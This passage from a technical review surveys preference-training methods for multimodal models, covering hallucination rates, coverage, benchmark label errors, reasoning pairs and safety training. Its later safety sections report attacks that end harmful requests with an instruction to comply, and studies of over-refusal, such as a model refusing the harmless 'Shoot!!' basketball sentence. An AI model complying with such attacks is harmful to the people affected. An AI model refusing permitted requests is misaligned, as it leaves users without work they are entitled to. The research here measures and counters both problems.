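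Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, dispense with an outside judge during preference training. They first fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 on 5,700 examples from RLHF-V. The model then writes five answers to each question, and the implicit reward from DPO scores them by measuring how much the latest training raised each answer's average log-probability per token. The program calculates this once with the image and once without it:

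score = r_image − 0.7 · max(0, r_text − r_image)

Suppose the fine-tuning raised the accurate street description by 0.30 with the photograph and 0.20 without it, giving it a score of 0.30. If the description with the pedestrian rose by 0.10 with the photograph and 0.25 without it, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.15, and the score is about zero. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form the pair. Li and colleagues describe the method as free of external feedback during preference alignment, but the scores still depend on the human corrections used in the fine-tuning.

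They compared these pairs with the fixed human pairs from RLHF-V. The figures are the share of the 7B model's Object HalBench descriptions that contain an invented object.

| Fine-tuned first | Preference pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Human corrections | 43.3% | 31.0% | 27.3% |
| No | Own answers | 43.3% | 23.6% | 18.3% |
| Yes | Human corrections | 24.0% | 19.0% | 17.3% |
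| Yes | Own answers | 24.0% | 17.3% | 8.7% |

The model's own answers helped more than the human pairs, especially in the second round, when the program had collected new answers but the human pairs stayed the same. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of fresh data from that of familiar wording. It does allow a rough check on OPA-DPO's explanation, which implies that fine-tuning on RLHF-V should make that dataset's corrections easier for DPO to learn. Two rounds of DPO on the human pairs removed 28% of the remaining hallucinations after fine-tuning, but 37% without it.

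Scores calculated without the image still brought the rate down to 15.2% after two rounds, only slightly higher than the 14.1% for scores that always used it. The combined formula reached 8.7%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 59% to 50% in the first round and did not improve in the second.

### Easy pairs and the tokens a model finds hard

Off-policy pairs can also be too easy. If the two answers differ in style, or one contains an absurd error, the model can tell them apart without relying much on the image. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) studied such pairs in a dataset of 180,000 pairs, using LLaVA-1.5-7B. It classed a pair as easy when CLIP scored the chosen answer as a much better match for the image, or when LLaVA already assigned that answer a much higher probability. During training, the reward gap on new pairs grew quickly for easy ones and stayed small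 for hard ones. *DAMA* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same pattern and responded by adjusting β for each pair.

DA-DPO multiplies the margin by a factor between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest. At the start of training, the gradient from the easiest pairs is twice as large as from the hardest. With β at 0.2, once the gap in log-probability reaches 10, the margin is 2 for the hardest pairs and 4 for the easiest, and the gradient from the easiest is less than a third as large. Training therefore finishes with easy pairs sooner, rather than ignoring them.

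On AMBER, 36.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers contained a hallucination before training, 35.7% after DPO and 28.0% after DA-DPO. Removing easy pairs altogether was less reliable. On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate was 43.3% with all pairs, 38.3% without the easiest quarter and 42.7% without the easiest half.

Training on harder pairs does not always give better results. Qiu and colleagues split the data into quarters by difficulty and trained a separate model on each. When they measured difficulty using LLaVA's probabilities, the hardest quarter gave the highest hallucination rate on AMBER (35.4%) and the second easiest gave the lowest (30.5%). In some of the hardest pairs, the rejected answer is correct. Yu and colleagues allow for this by giving the most weight to borderline pairs and less to the easiest and hardest.

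Difficulty also varies within an answer. Some methods give more weight to tokens whose probability depends strongly on the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, object that the model already sees these details well. Their method, UE-DPO, looks for details the model misses. Suppose the chosen answer mentions a bakery, but the model would predict "café" from a very noisy copy of the photograph. If the model still scores "café" above "bakery" with the clear photograph, UE-DPO treats "bakery" as uncertain. It gives uncertain tokens in the chosen answer up to 30% more weight if noise hardly affects their scores. In the rejected answer, it reduces the penalty on uncertain tokens that do depend on the image, since some of them may be correct.

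The benefit of UE-DPO's weighting depended on the data. With RLHF-V's pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER was 22.9% after DPO and 17.4% after UE-DPO. With RLAIF-V's larger set, in which both answers in a pair come from the same model, the rates were 13.4% and 12.5%, so the weighting added little when the data was better.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RLHF-V, whose original answers came from older models. Plain DPO still cut the model's hallucination rate on AMBER from 44.4% to 22.6%, and UE-DPO cut it to 14.7%. On MMHal-Bench, DPO raised the rate from 49% to 52%, while UE-DPO lowered it to 41%.

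Schulman's explanation of hallucination makes a risk of this method clear. If the encoder can't read the sign, putting more weight on "bakery" teaches the model to guess. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in an example where the uncertain words refer to people too small for the model to make out.

### Scoring a group of answers instead of a pair

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is an online method and does not need preference pairs. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 to train a text model on mathematics. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and a reward model or a fixed rule scores each one. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

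advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The three street descriptions from the RLAIF-V example had scores of 0, −1 and −3. Their average is −1.33 and their standard deviation is 1.25, which gives advantages of about 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. Training makes every token in the first two answers more probable and every token in the third less probable, in proportion to their advantages. This also lowers the probability of "two grey cars" in the third answer, even though that detail is correct. As in PPO, a limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too quickly, and the original version includes a KL penalty. The group average replaces PPO's value model, so developers have one fewer large model to train.

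The second description calls the grey cars red, but it still gets a positive advantage because its score is above average. GRPO can therefore reinforce an answer that contains errors, as can training on pairs in which both answers contain errors. If all the answers have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When the scores differ only slightly, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference, even if it is just noise in the reward.

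Training on a model's own newly generated answers does not make up for a poor reward model. Amirloo and colleagues tried PPO and RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others. With a reward model trained on POVID, the policy's answers collapsed. With one trained on VLFeedback, the policy trained stably, but RLOO scored 2.72 on MMHal-Bench, against 2.75 for the model before preference alignment and 3.07 for offline DPO on POVID's pairs. PPO scored 3.09.

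## Do aligned models see better, or do they say less?

A model can hallucinate less because it grounds its answers in the image more reliably, or because it mentions fewer things. Most hallucination rates do not separate these two causes, since they divide the number of false claims in an answer by the total number of claims.

### How a caption gains by leaving things out

Suppose an image contains 12 objects. One caption names 10 objects, 2 of which are not there. Its hallucination rate is 20%, and it covers 8 of the 12 real objects, or 67%. Another caption names only 4 objects, all of them real, so its hallucination rate is zero and its coverage is 33%. A test that measures only hallucination ranks the second caption higher, although the first names twice as many real objects.

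One way to combine the two measures is the harmonic mean:

score = 2 × faithfulness × coverage / (faithfulness + coverage)

Faithfulness here is the share of mentioned objects that are real. The first caption scores 0.73 and the second 0.50, because the harmonic mean stays low when either part is low. This reverses the ranking but assumes that a missing object matters about as much as an invented one. Someone who has to act on every word may still prefer the second caption.

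The results for mDPO, which adds image comparisons to DPO, show how much this choice matters. On AMBER, mDPO cut the share of Bunny's answers containing a hallucination from 64.9% to 37.7%, but coverage fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. Wang and colleagues call the fall minor given the other improvements, but the harmonic mean calculated from their figures drops from 82.3 to 78.9. Plain DPO leaves it almost unchanged at 82.1. With LLaVA-1.5, which initially covered only 51.8% of the objects, mDPO did not reduce coverage, and the harmonic mean rose from 66.4 to 67.7.

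### How much can a model gain by stopping early?

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four public models made from it by preference training, and measured how much of their improvement the original model could match just by saying less. The four were RLAIF-V; CHAIR-DPO; CSR, in which the model scores its own answers with help from CLIP; and HA-DPO, whose rejected answers contain inserted hallucinations.

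At every step of an answer, a model scores the token that would end the answer. Lee added a constant to this score in the original model to make it stop sooner, and chose the constant so that its captions covered as many objects as the aligned model's. If the aligned model still hallucinates less than this adjusted model, lower coverage cannot be the reason.

The table gives results for 500 COCO images. The last column is the share of the reduction in false mentions that the original model matched by stopping early.

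| Model | False mentions | Coverage | Different objects per caption | Words | Matched by stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 | unclear |

HA-DPO's improvement was too small for a reliable percentage. Asking the original model for a brief description produced fewer false mentions (11.5%) and higher coverage (79.0%) than HA-DPO.

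On a second set of 500 COCO images, stopping early matched 58% of the reduction in hallucination for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR. The models differed more on AMBER, where stopping early matched all of CSR's improvement but only 20% of RLAIF-V's, because RLAIF-V had lost less than two points of coverage.

Stopping early helps because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. Preference training also removed mostly late objects, including real ones. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR left out 3–7% of the real objects in the first third of the original model's list, but 36–51% of those in the last third.

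However, the trained models did not write much less, and RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's. When Lee matched captions by length instead of coverage, stopping early accounted for at most 22% of the improvement in these three models. Checking length alone would therefore miss most of the effect.

Lee also made the three models write longer captions by lowering the score of the end token. This recovered only 2–9% of the lost coverage on COCO, because about 95% of the added mentions were of objects already in the caption. For example, RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that had already mentioned the people and the cake.

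The original model's captions included nearly half of the real objects that each of the three trained models missed. But about 60% of all the objects that only the original model named were not in the image, so by omitting these objects, the trained models removed more incorrect mentions than correct ones.

In another experiment, Lee tested whether the models had learned to use the image by measuring how training changed the log-probability of each object word in the original model's captions. RLAIF-V lowered it by 2.7 on average for real objects and by 6.9 for invented ones. This difference of 4.2 shrank to 0.9 when Lee replaced the picture with an unrelated one, so most of it depended on the image. For the other three models, the difference was below 0.6 and was no larger with the correct picture than with an unrelated one.

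Of the four models, only RLAIF-V shows clear signs of having learned to check objects against the image. All four start from the same 2023 model. The experiments cover only objects, so they do not show whether training improved descriptions of colours or positions.

### Earlier methods on a newer model

In *Beyond Saying Less*, the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several earlier methods and with their own, SCAPO, to compare the results. For DPO and its variants, they built preference pairs from Qwen2.5-VL's own answers, labelled by the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The caption scores below are harmonic means of faithfulness and coverage, multiplied by 100. PhD is another hallucination test. VCD and OPERA change how the model chooses words without training it.

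| Method | AMBER captions | COCO captions | AMBER yes/no accuracy | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9% | 66.6 |
| VCD | 76.5 | 72.7 | 83.8% | 69.2 |
| OPERA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 84.5% | 68.5 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8% | 61.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 82.9% | 70.3 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 74.2 | 85.4% | 68.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 85.4% | 67.3 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 83.8% | 66.6 |
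| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 87.4% | 72.6 |

Most of the earlier methods barely improved the captions. OPA-DPO, which fine-tunes the model on corrected answers before DPO, lowered the AMBER caption score by almost nine points but improved accuracy on yes/no questions. DPO, by contrast, slightly improved the captions but lost 12 points on yes/no questions. Running only one of these tests would have led to the wrong conclusion about either method.

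GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit, made the captions less informative here. When asked for a detailed description, the model gave an average of 31.7 separate facts per answer, down from 41.6. This result depends on the reward. In runs that gave one reward to the whole answer, penalising only hallucinations cut the hallucination rate to 4%, but coverage collapsed. Rewarding the harmonic mean raised coverage, but the hallucination rate rose to 17%.

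For Qwen2.5-VL, the AMBER caption score mostly measures coverage, because the model made few errors to begin with. Only 4.9% of the objects it mentioned were invented, and it covered 64.0% of the real ones. Removing every hallucination without changing coverage would raise its score only to 78.0, so a method that is good at removing the last errors improves the score little.

### Rewarding each part of a sentence

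SCAPO, short for subsentence-level credit assignment for on-policy optimization, is an online method that splits each answer into parts of sentences and rewards each part separately. A part with any invented object gets −1. A part with no invented object gets +1 if it names at least one real object for the first time, and 0 if it only repeats earlier ones. A part that names no object gets −0.1, which discourages empty remarks. A description of the street photograph might earn:

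| Part of the answer | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Two grey cars stand on the street," | +1 | new real objects |
| "a pedestrian waits at the traffic lights," | −1 | invented pedestrian |
| "the cars are parked," | 0 | repeated object |
| "and the mood is calm." | −0.1 | no object |

Training makes the words in the first part more probable and those in the second less probable. SCAPO also penalises the traffic lights, which are real, because they are in the same part as the pedestrian. The rule checks only objects, not their colours or positions.

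The rewards need labels for as many objects as possible. COCO labels cover only 80 kinds, so many correct mentions would earn nothing. The researchers built the DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence) dataset, which marks each of 160 kinds of object as present or absent in 5,000 COCO training images. They chose the 160 from objects that Qwen2.5-VL often mentions. With these labels, the rewards could cover an average of 5.1 objects per answer, compared with 2.7 using COCO's.

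Qwen3.6-27B did the labelling. People then checked 30 random images for each kind of object, refined the labelling instructions when they found a mistake, and repeated the check with new samples until they found none. This is a fairly weak guarantee, since 30 correct labels in a row would not be surprising even with an error rate of 5%.

SCAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL's coverage on AMBER from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of invented objects barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. The model named more real objects at nearly the same error rate, so it was not saying less. The image encoder stayed frozen during training, so the model must have made better use of visual information it already received. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a difference of six answers out of 96.

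An independent test would probably show a smaller advantage. The researchers ran the rival methods themselves, and those methods' developers might have chosen better settings. The training labels also resemble some of the tests. When the researchers trained SCAPO with COCO labels instead, coverage rose from 64.3% to 78.8% as measured by COCO labels, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% as measured by DOPA labels on COCO images. The model had mainly learned to name the kinds of object included in COCO's labels.

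Unlike the original model, the SCAPO model described the image before answering yes/no questions and had that description available when it answered. Adding this step to the original model, without SCAPO training, raised its accuracy on AMBER from 83.9% to 86.9%. SCAPO training added only another 0.5 points. The gain from SCAPO was also smaller on a newer model, Qwen3-VL, whose AMBER caption score rose from 76.0 to 78.8.

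### Remedies that work while the model writes

VCD, or visual contrastive decoding, runs the model on both the original image and a noisy copy, then favours words whose score depends on the clear image:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the original image − α × score with the noisy copy

Suppose "pedestrian" scores 5 with either image, while "car" scores 4.5 with the clear image and 3 with the noisy one. With α at 1, "pedestrian" stays at 5 and "car" rises to 6, so the model chooses "car". OPERA instead penalises continuations that rely too heavily on a few earlier tokens, and can go back and choose a different word.

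Neither method changed the caption scores in *Beyond Saying Less* by more than half a point, although both improved the PhD score by about as much as some of the training methods did. Both work without preference data, but VCD roughly doubles the computation for every answer.

There is also evidence that VCD does not work as intended. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that it mainly makes LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" more often. On the easiest version of POPE, the model without VCD answered "yes" to only 39.2% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for half of them. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On harder questions about a different set of images, the model already answered "yes" too often, and VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

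VCD also has a rule that excludes improbable words. When a model picks words at random according to their probabilities, this rule makes it choose the most probable word nearly every time, which by itself reduces errors. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept the rule but replaced the difference between the two images with random noise of similar size, and the captions scored as well or better. VCD can even do worse than a model that already picks the most probable word. In *FADE* (2026), it raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 49.8% to 58.6%.

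Other decoding methods, like preference training, lower coverage when they reduce hallucination. VISTA, also tested in *FADE*, cut that share to 19.2%, but coverage fell from 80.6% to 62.6%. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods on three older models and found that hallucination and coverage tended to rise and fall together, with correlations of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Only CAAC and CEI, both developed by Fazli and colleagues, reduced hallucination on CHAIR without losing coverage.

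### How far to trust the tests

POPE's labels contain many errors. Amirloo and colleagues noticed that their models' scores stayed between 86% and 88% even when other results improved. They reviewed 100 answers scored as wrong on POPE and found the label incorrect or disputable in about 20. Some disputes were about definitions, such as whether a truck counts as a car.

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 POPE images. Among questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with only 1.7% and 4.3% for "no". POPE therefore penalises some models for correctly denying that an object is present. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place among 17 models.

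As models improve, label errors make up a larger share of their remaining mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) examined 234 answers that its system gave after a single look at the image and that POPE marked wrong. Under corrected labels, 137 of them were right and 41 were excluded as ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors. Relabelling also does not make POPE much harder. Many models in Neuhaus and Hein's comparison exceed 90% on both kinds of question, so the test has little room to show further progress.

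POPE scores also depend on how readily a model says "yes", which preference training can change in either direction. Lee found that RLAIF-V answered "yes" less often than LLaVA-1.5 and lost 3.4 to 5.6 points of accuracy. When Lee adjusted the original model's threshold so that it said "yes" as often as each of the four trained models, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of theirs. Neuhaus and Hein's results show the opposite shift in a preference-trained version of InternVL2.5-26B, which missed fewer objects than the standard version but wrongly reported absent ones in about 319 cases instead of 215, out of some 1,550.

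The judge in MMHal-Bench does not see the image, so it can mark a correct detail as a hallucination if the written reference leaves it out. It can also miss hallucinations. Amirloo and colleagues compared two models' answers by hand and disagreed with the judge in 21 of 96 cases. Their own version of the benchmark therefore uses GPT-4o as the judge and shows it the image.

Giving the judge the image can reverse a result. After online DPO on the POVID questions, LLaVA 1.6-7B's score fell from 2.95 to 2.88 with the text-only judge but rose from 2.75 to 2.94 with the judge given the image. A judge that penalises correct detail also rewards a model for giving less detail.

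Amirloo and colleagues also found that CHAIR scores were noisy and did not always match model quality. One reason may be that CHAIR counts every mention of an object. A caption that mentions four real objects and one invented object has an error share of 20%. If it then mentions one of the real objects five more times, the share drops to 10%, though the caption contains no new information. In Lee's experiments, 57–65% of the object mentions on COCO were repeats. Counting each object once per caption nearly doubled LLaVA-1.5's error share, from 14.4% to 26.4%.

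### What a fair comparison should report

A fair comparison should report hallucination and coverage for the same captions and count each object once. A combined score is useful only alongside these two measures, because it doesn't show which one changed. For yes/no questions, the comparison should report the share of "yes" answers as well as accuracy. At least one test should use images and labels unrelated to the training data. If one model describes the image before answering, the other should too. Coverage usually counts only objects, so colours, numbers, positions and text need separate tests.

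Where coverage has changed, the comparison should also show the two models at equal coverage. Lee did this by stopping the original model early, and also by taking objects that the original model had named with high confidence and adding them to the trained models' captions. On the second set of COCO images, adding objects raised CHAIR-DPO's coverage from 64.6% to 79.5%, close to the original model's 80.1%. But it also raised CHAIR-DPO's error share, counting each object once, from 7.6% to 25.0%, compared with 26.9% for the original model. RLAIF-V kept a larger advantage, with an error share of 21.6% at nearly the same coverage.

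## What else does preference alignment change besides hallucination?

A preference pair can capture any difference between two answers, not just whether one invents an object. Developers therefore also use preference alignment to improve reasoning and style and to make models refuse harmful requests. They have extended it to models that take video and sound.

### Three million pairs for reasoning

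Many open multimodal models of 2024 did worse when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. InternVL2-8B scored 58.3% on MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, when it answered directly, but 56.8% when it reasoned step by step. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) attributes the drop to instruction tuning, which gives a model no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. When the reasoning runs to several hundred tokens, an early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

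Wang and colleagues' remedy is mixed preference optimization (MPO), which they used to train on MMPR, a dataset of about 3 million pairs written by InternVL2 models. About 2.5 million of the pairs come from questions with a known answer, mainly about science, mathematics, charts and text in images. The model writes up to 32 solutions to each question. Solutions that reach the known answer can be the chosen answers, and those that reach a different answer or none can be the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues left general questions about photographs out of this set because the known answer is often a single word, and a program could mark a correct synonym as wrong.

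This check covers only the final answer, so a chosen solution may contain poor reasoning. In one example from the paper, the question is why somebody would have a teddy bear, coloured pencils and a patterned blanket. The chosen solution rules out a child as the owner because that wouldn't explain the blanket, but its own answer doesn't explain the blanket either.

The other 750,000 pairs come from questions without a clear known answer. The program keeps the first half of an answer and has the model write a new second half without the image. The original is the chosen answer and the new version is the rejected one. For the street photograph, the model might continue "Two grey cars stand on an empty street" with "as a cyclist rides past." The method resembles BDHS, but it cuts the answer only once and removes the image completely. It shares the weakness that nothing checks that the new half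 is false.

Wang and colleagues tested these rejected answers by pairing them with the chosen answers from RLAIF-V. Training on these pairs reduced the share of InternVL2-8B's Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 18.4% to 7.6%, compared with 7.3% for RLAIF-V's own pairs. Producing a pair took 58% as many tokens as claim-by-claim checking. The hallucination rate depended on where the answer was cut. On MMHal-Bench, it was 31.3% when the model rewrote half of each answer, but 40.6%, the same as before training, when it rewrote the last three quarters.

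### The three parts of the MPO loss

MPO adds up three losses:

loss = 0.8 · preference loss + 0.2 · quality loss + 1 · generation loss

The preference loss is ordinary DPO, which teaches the model which of two answers is better. The quality loss judges each answer separately, using the implicit reward r from DPO:

quality loss = − log sigmoid(r(chosen) − δ) − log sigmoid(δ − r(rejected))

Here δ is a running average of earlier rewards, so the loss falls when the chosen answer scores above the average and the rejected one below it. The generation loss, which teaches the model how to write the chosen answer, is the imitation loss from instruction tuning applied to that answer and divided by its length.

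Plain DPO needs this support because it can make even the chosen answers less probable, especially long ones. The chosen solutions to questions with known answers average 300 tokens. If every token loses 1% of its probability, a solution of that length becomes about 20 times less probable, whereas a one-token answer loses only 1%. After plain DPO, 16.4% of InternVL2-8B's answers were too garbled or repetitive to yield a final answer. With the generation loss added, the share was 0.4%, and with full MPO it was 0.3%.

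The two training results in the earlier DPO example show how the generation loss helps. Both had a DPO loss of 0.437, but the accurate description's log-probability was −38 in one and −43 in the other. For a 16-token description, the generation loss is 2.38 in the first case and 2.69 in the second, so MPO favours the first, which keeps the accurate description more probable.

Wang and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B on preference pairs made from the training questions of M3CoT, a test of reasoning across several subjects, and then compared the parts of the loss on that test.

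| Training | Direct answers | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| Imitation of chosen answers | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| DPO | 75.8% | 72.7% |
| DPO and quality loss | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| DPO and generation loss | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| Full MPO | 77.7% | 79.1% |

Adding the quality loss to DPO repaired its step-by-step reasoning almost as well as adding the generation loss, which the paper calls a key component. Using all three together gained only another 0.2 points over DPO with the generation loss.

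### How much of the gain came from preferences

After training on all of MMPR, InternVL2-8B scored 67.0% on MathVista when reasoning step by step. The published gain of 8.7 points is measured against the original model's direct answers. The gain is 10.2 points when both models reason step by step and 6.2 points when both answer directly.

Imitation accounts for much of this gain. A model trained only to reproduce the chosen answers reached 64.2% with step-by-step reasoning, 7.4 points above the original model, and MPO added another 2.8. The imitation-trained model also scored higher with step-by-step reasoning than without it (62.7%), which weakens the argument that imitation itself causes models to lose accuracy when they reason step by step. The original model may have lacked good examples of step-by-step solutions. On POPE, however, the imitation-trained model still lost accuracy when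 it reasoned first (from 86.5 to 84.0), while the MPO model gained (from 87.0 to 88.1).

MPO also raised the scores of the much larger InternVL2-76B, from 67.5% to 70.9% on MathVista and from 23.7% to 30.6% on MathVision, a harder mathematics test.

### Answers that people would rather read

A correct answer can still be too short or badly organised. In *OmniAlign-V*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that multimodal instruction tuning made models worse at answering open-ended questions. They built training data with more demanding questions and more varied answer formats. They also built MM-AlignBench, which tests how well answers match human preferences. DPO on their preference pairs raised InternVL2-8B's score on this test from 31.4 to 64.7.

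The MPO version of the same model scored 40.1, so training on reasoning pairs seems to have improved open-ended answers much less. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different tables, which give different scores (20.6 and 9.5) for the same LLaVA-NeXT baseline. Zhao and colleagues also designed both the training data and the test, so the test may favour the kind of answer the training data teaches.

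Preference training may improve helpfulness partly because the model learns to imitate a stronger one. Amirloo and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on VLFeedback, outscored the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models in the same family on LLaVA-Bench. They compare this to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers.

Developers can try to change the style of a model's answers without damaging its other skills. The instruction-tuned version of *M2-omni* often gave answers that were too brief or poorly formatted. When its developers used DPO to correct this, they added an instruction-tuning loss with a weight of 0.3. They also limited the update to 5% of the language model's weights to prevent it from forgetting what it had learned.

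### Harmful requests that depend on the picture

"How do I get in without anyone noticing?" could be a question about a surprise party, but with the street photograph of closed shops, it may be a request for help with a burglary. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of pictures on its own collection of harmful requests, BeaverTails-V. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the requests without the pictures and 27.6% with them.

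In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built about 100,000 preference pairs covering 53 kinds of harm. They searched a public image collection for pictures related to each kind, and had Gemini write an easy question, a harder question and a provocative statement for each picture. Twelve models responded, and the team paired responses from models with different safety records. GPT-4V chose the better response in each pair based on harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair once in each order, and the team discarded pairs on which its choice changed.

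The labels were noisy. An automatic safety classifier marked 11.7% of the chosen answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. Training on them with either DPO or PPO still reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers on the project's own test from 44.15% to zero. The same classifier helped to select the training pairs and measured this result, but results on outside tests also improved. On MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful questions with pictures, DPO reduced the share of successful attacks from 20.5% to 0.6%.

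The contrast between good and bad answers in the training pairs mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on about 10,000 pairs each, then attacked them with harmful text requests that ended in an instruction to comply. The attacks succeeded 65.4% of the time when all the training answers came from the three safest models and 60.8% when they came from the five least safe. When the answers came from all twelve models, the attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time.

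### Refusing harmless requests

A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so a safety test also needs to include harmless requests that look dangerous. In one such test, the input shows people playing basketball, and the model must classify the sentence "Shoot!!" as safe or unsafe. A model trained on safety examples refused to answer because the word could also refer to violence.

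*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success (the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) and over-refusal (the share of harmless requests that the model refused) in LLaVA-CoT, a multimodal model that reasons before answering. The study used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs, so its results show a risk of safety training in general.

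| Training data | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| The model's own guided answers | 1.7% | 55.9% |

Stronger outside models wrote the reasoning in Think-in-Safety. For the last row, Yousaf and colleagues kept the same requests but had LLaVA-CoT write the training answers itself. For the harmful requests, one prompt guided it to identify the danger and another guided its final answer. The resulting model was safer and refused fewer harmless requests than the one trained on Think-in-Safety, which fits the earlier evidence for on-policy data, but it still refused far more of them than before training. On a second model, R1-OneVision, the method reduced over-refusal from 69.5% to 58.7% but doubled attack success from 1.3% to 2.6%.

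*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal in text models to the harmless words and phrases that harmful training requests also contain. The model can learn to refuse whenever they appear. For example, if every training request about entering a shop is a burglary question with a refusal, the model may refuse to say when a bakery opens. Preference pairs could teach the same shortcut if refusals are always the chosen answers to a certain kind of request, so the data should also include similar requests for which the helpful answer is preferred.

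### Video and sound

Models that take both video and sound can hallucinate details of one based on the other. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni was given a video of a bus whose soundtrack had only engine noise and a horn, and it answered that people were talking. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained this model to rely more on both inputs in *OMNIDPO*, using 9,141 preference pairs from 1,076 videos.

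To make the pairs, an audio model first describes the soundtrack. A vision-language model then writes one answer using the video and that description, and another using the video alone. The first is the chosen answer, because without the description the model has to ignore or guess the sounds. Two people checked each example, and the researchers removed the faulty ones.

The loss combines ordinary DPO with two comparisons like mDPO's, one between the clear video and a noisy copy and the other between clear and noisy sound.

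AVHBench uses yes/no questions to test whether audio leads a model to make mistakes about the video, and whether video leads it to make mistakes about the audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the first kind of question was 74.1% before training, 71.7% with DPO alone and 84.4% with OmniDPO. On the second kind, the corresponding figures were 67.6%, 68.7% and 77.5%. The gains for MiniCPM-o-2.6, another audio-visual model, were only 2.2 and 3.9 points.

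Part of Qwen2.5-Omni's gain came from answering "yes" less often. On the questions about what is visible, the share of absent things it correctly denied rose from 60% to about 90% after training, but the share of present things it recognised fell from 89% to 79%. Fewer "yes" answers cannot explain the whole gain, because its accuracy rose much more on absent things than it fell on present ones.

Chen and colleagues also show that training for one type of input can harm a model's handling of another. When training included the video comparison but not the audio one, the model's success at rejecting false claims about sound on a second benchmark fell from 78.0% to 63.0%. With both comparisons, it rose to 83.5%. The training did not fix poor perception, though. The model still reported water in a map whose roads looked like rivers.

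### Does general ability suffer?

LLaVA-RLHF's early results on MMBench were mixed, and later results for other methods depend on what the preference pairs train the model to do. The table compares scores before and after preference training. MMMU has college-level questions with images. The SPA-VL results are from training on 30,000 pairs.

| Training | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
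| LLaVA-RLHF | 7B | MMBench | 52.1 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 13B | MMBench | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| SPA-VL with DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMBench | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| SPA-VL with DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | 85.9 | 78.6 |
| SPA-VL with PPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMBench | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| SPA-VL with PPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | 85.9 | 82.8 |
| MPO | InternVL2-8B | MMMU | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| MPO | InternVL2-8B | 13 text-only tests | 62.1 | 63.0 |

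Zhang and colleagues conclude that general ability did not decline significantly. That fits the MMBench scores but not the seven-point drop on POPE. DPO also lowered accuracy at reading text in images (TextVQA) from 46.1% to 43.1%. PPO lowered the POPE and TextVQA scores less than DPO did, and the resulting model was about as safe.

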